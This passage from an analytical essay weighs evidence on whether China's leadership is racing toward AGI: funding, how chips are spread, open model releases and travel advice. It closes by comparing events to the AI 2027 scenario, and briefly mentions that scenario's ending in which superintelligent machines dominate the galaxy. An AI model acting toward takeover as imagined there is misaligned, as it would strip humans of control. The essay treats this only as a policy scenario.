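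The Skeptic points out that the Chinese funding comes to $28 billion a year, against the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and its partners intended to spend on Stargate, their data-centre project. The Chinese money also covers chips, data, robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. State banks prefer safe borrowers, so they are an odd choice to finance a gamble on AGI. The state's third semiconductor fund, worth $47 billion, fits any of the readings, because a country also needs chips for cars and missiles.

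Private investment was also smaller than in the United States. Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon alone spent $77.8 billion in 2024. All these figures are from early 2025, but the gap remained in 2026, when Transformer put Chinese companies' investment in AGI at a fraction of what Western laboratories spend. It compared the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised, including its stock market listing, with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI alone.

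How China distributed its chips is better evidence than how many it had, because it could change the distribution without help from abroad. ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. Local governments and companies had spread them over many small data centres, some of which were partly idle. The Believer blames export controls. That is fair for the most advanced chips, but export controls do not explain why the chips China did have were scattered.

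Official statements had shifted somewhat by 2026, when Li Qiang's report and the national plan both addressed the largest computing clusters. Yet Transformer reported that the government had made no concerted move to centralise computing, which it considers necessary for a serious state effort to reach AGI. Kyle Chan of Brookings described Chinese developers as racing instead on efficiency, adoption and AI in physical products. He attributed this to constraints on the industry as well as Beijing's policies, so some of the restraint may be involuntary.

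### Companies, open models and travel

The state has not chosen a single company as its national champion in AI. When Xi met business leaders in February 2025, the organisers gave the most prestigious seats to hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD. DeepSeek's Liang also met Li Qiang and reportedly discussed the coming work report with him, but the report's paragraph on AI was about using the technology and did not mention AGI. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have their own programmes for general-purpose AI, with their own pools of data and computing power. In DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, Loke sees a deliberate balance between state support and the market.

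Huawei is the closest to an exception, since it designs China's main AI chips and the leaders clearly favour it. But a favoured chipmaker serves every model developer in the country. The leaders' support for Huawei would be evidence of a sprint if the state told the company to sell most of its best chips to one laboratory.

Releasing models openly, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3, is still the action that fits worst with a winner-take-all view. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that by 2025 open Chinese models had pushed American companies, including OpenAI, to release more open models of their own, and they expect Beijing to keep supporting open release.

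This evidence also changes the invented estimate given earlier. If a leadership that held the winner-take-all view would allow such releases 30 per cent of the time, and one that did not would allow them 70 per cent of the time, the estimate falls from 21 to about 10 per cent. But a leadership that held the view might allow releases almost as readily as any other if its country was behind. If it would allow them 55 per cent of the time, the estimate falls only to about 18 per cent.

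There are some signs of tighter control. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that they might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. The second fear has a precedent, since Canada arrested a senior Huawei executive at Washington's request in 2018. The first would fit any government that thinks its AI secrets are valuable, whether or not it has a theory about AGI.

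In the summer of 2026, restrictions on the models themselves were only a possibility, though DigiChina described "tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures" between the two countries over their most advanced models. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. A ban on publishing the best models without a safety reason would be a much bigger change than travel advice.

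ChinaTalk said it would change its verdict if the government or major investors started to centralise resources radically and their public tone changed as well. The change in resources matters more, because leaders could centralise computing without announcing it, or adopt grander language about AGI without reallocating any chips.

### *AI 2027* and the summer of 2026

*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might develop and dates the point when China's leaders would change course. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, published by Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the scenario "speculative science fiction" and describes its two endings. In one, safety regulation leads to a benevolent AGI, and in the other, superintelligent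 machines come to dominate the galaxy.

In the scenario, China's leader has long preferred manufacturing to software and distrusts internet companies. In mid-2026, hawks in the Party persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI. He starts to nationalise AI research, first by making companies share what they know. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective led by the fictional company DeepCent, in a secure zone beside a nuclear power station. The collective uses almost half of China's AI computing power.

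*AI 2027* describes China's starting point reasonably well. Xi does put factories first, and China was short of chips. By mid-2026 he was also giving AI far more public attention, and a reader looking for the awakening in *AI 2027* could find some of its mood in the 8 July speech.

China's actions do not fit a plan to nationalise AI research. No research collective had appeared by July, and that month's most impressive Chinese model came from a private company that gave it away. If Xi had just begun such a plan, he would have had a strong reason to stop that release, but days later he praised open source in Shanghai.

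The comparison has limits because the scenario's first step could happen in secret. The government could order several companies to share research notes, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice until researchers relocated, commercial clouds ran short of chips, or companies stopped releasing open models. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also expect the merger to take about a year. The public evidence from the summer of 2026 counts against a sudden awakening on their schedule, but the summer of 2027 will be a better time to look for the collective.
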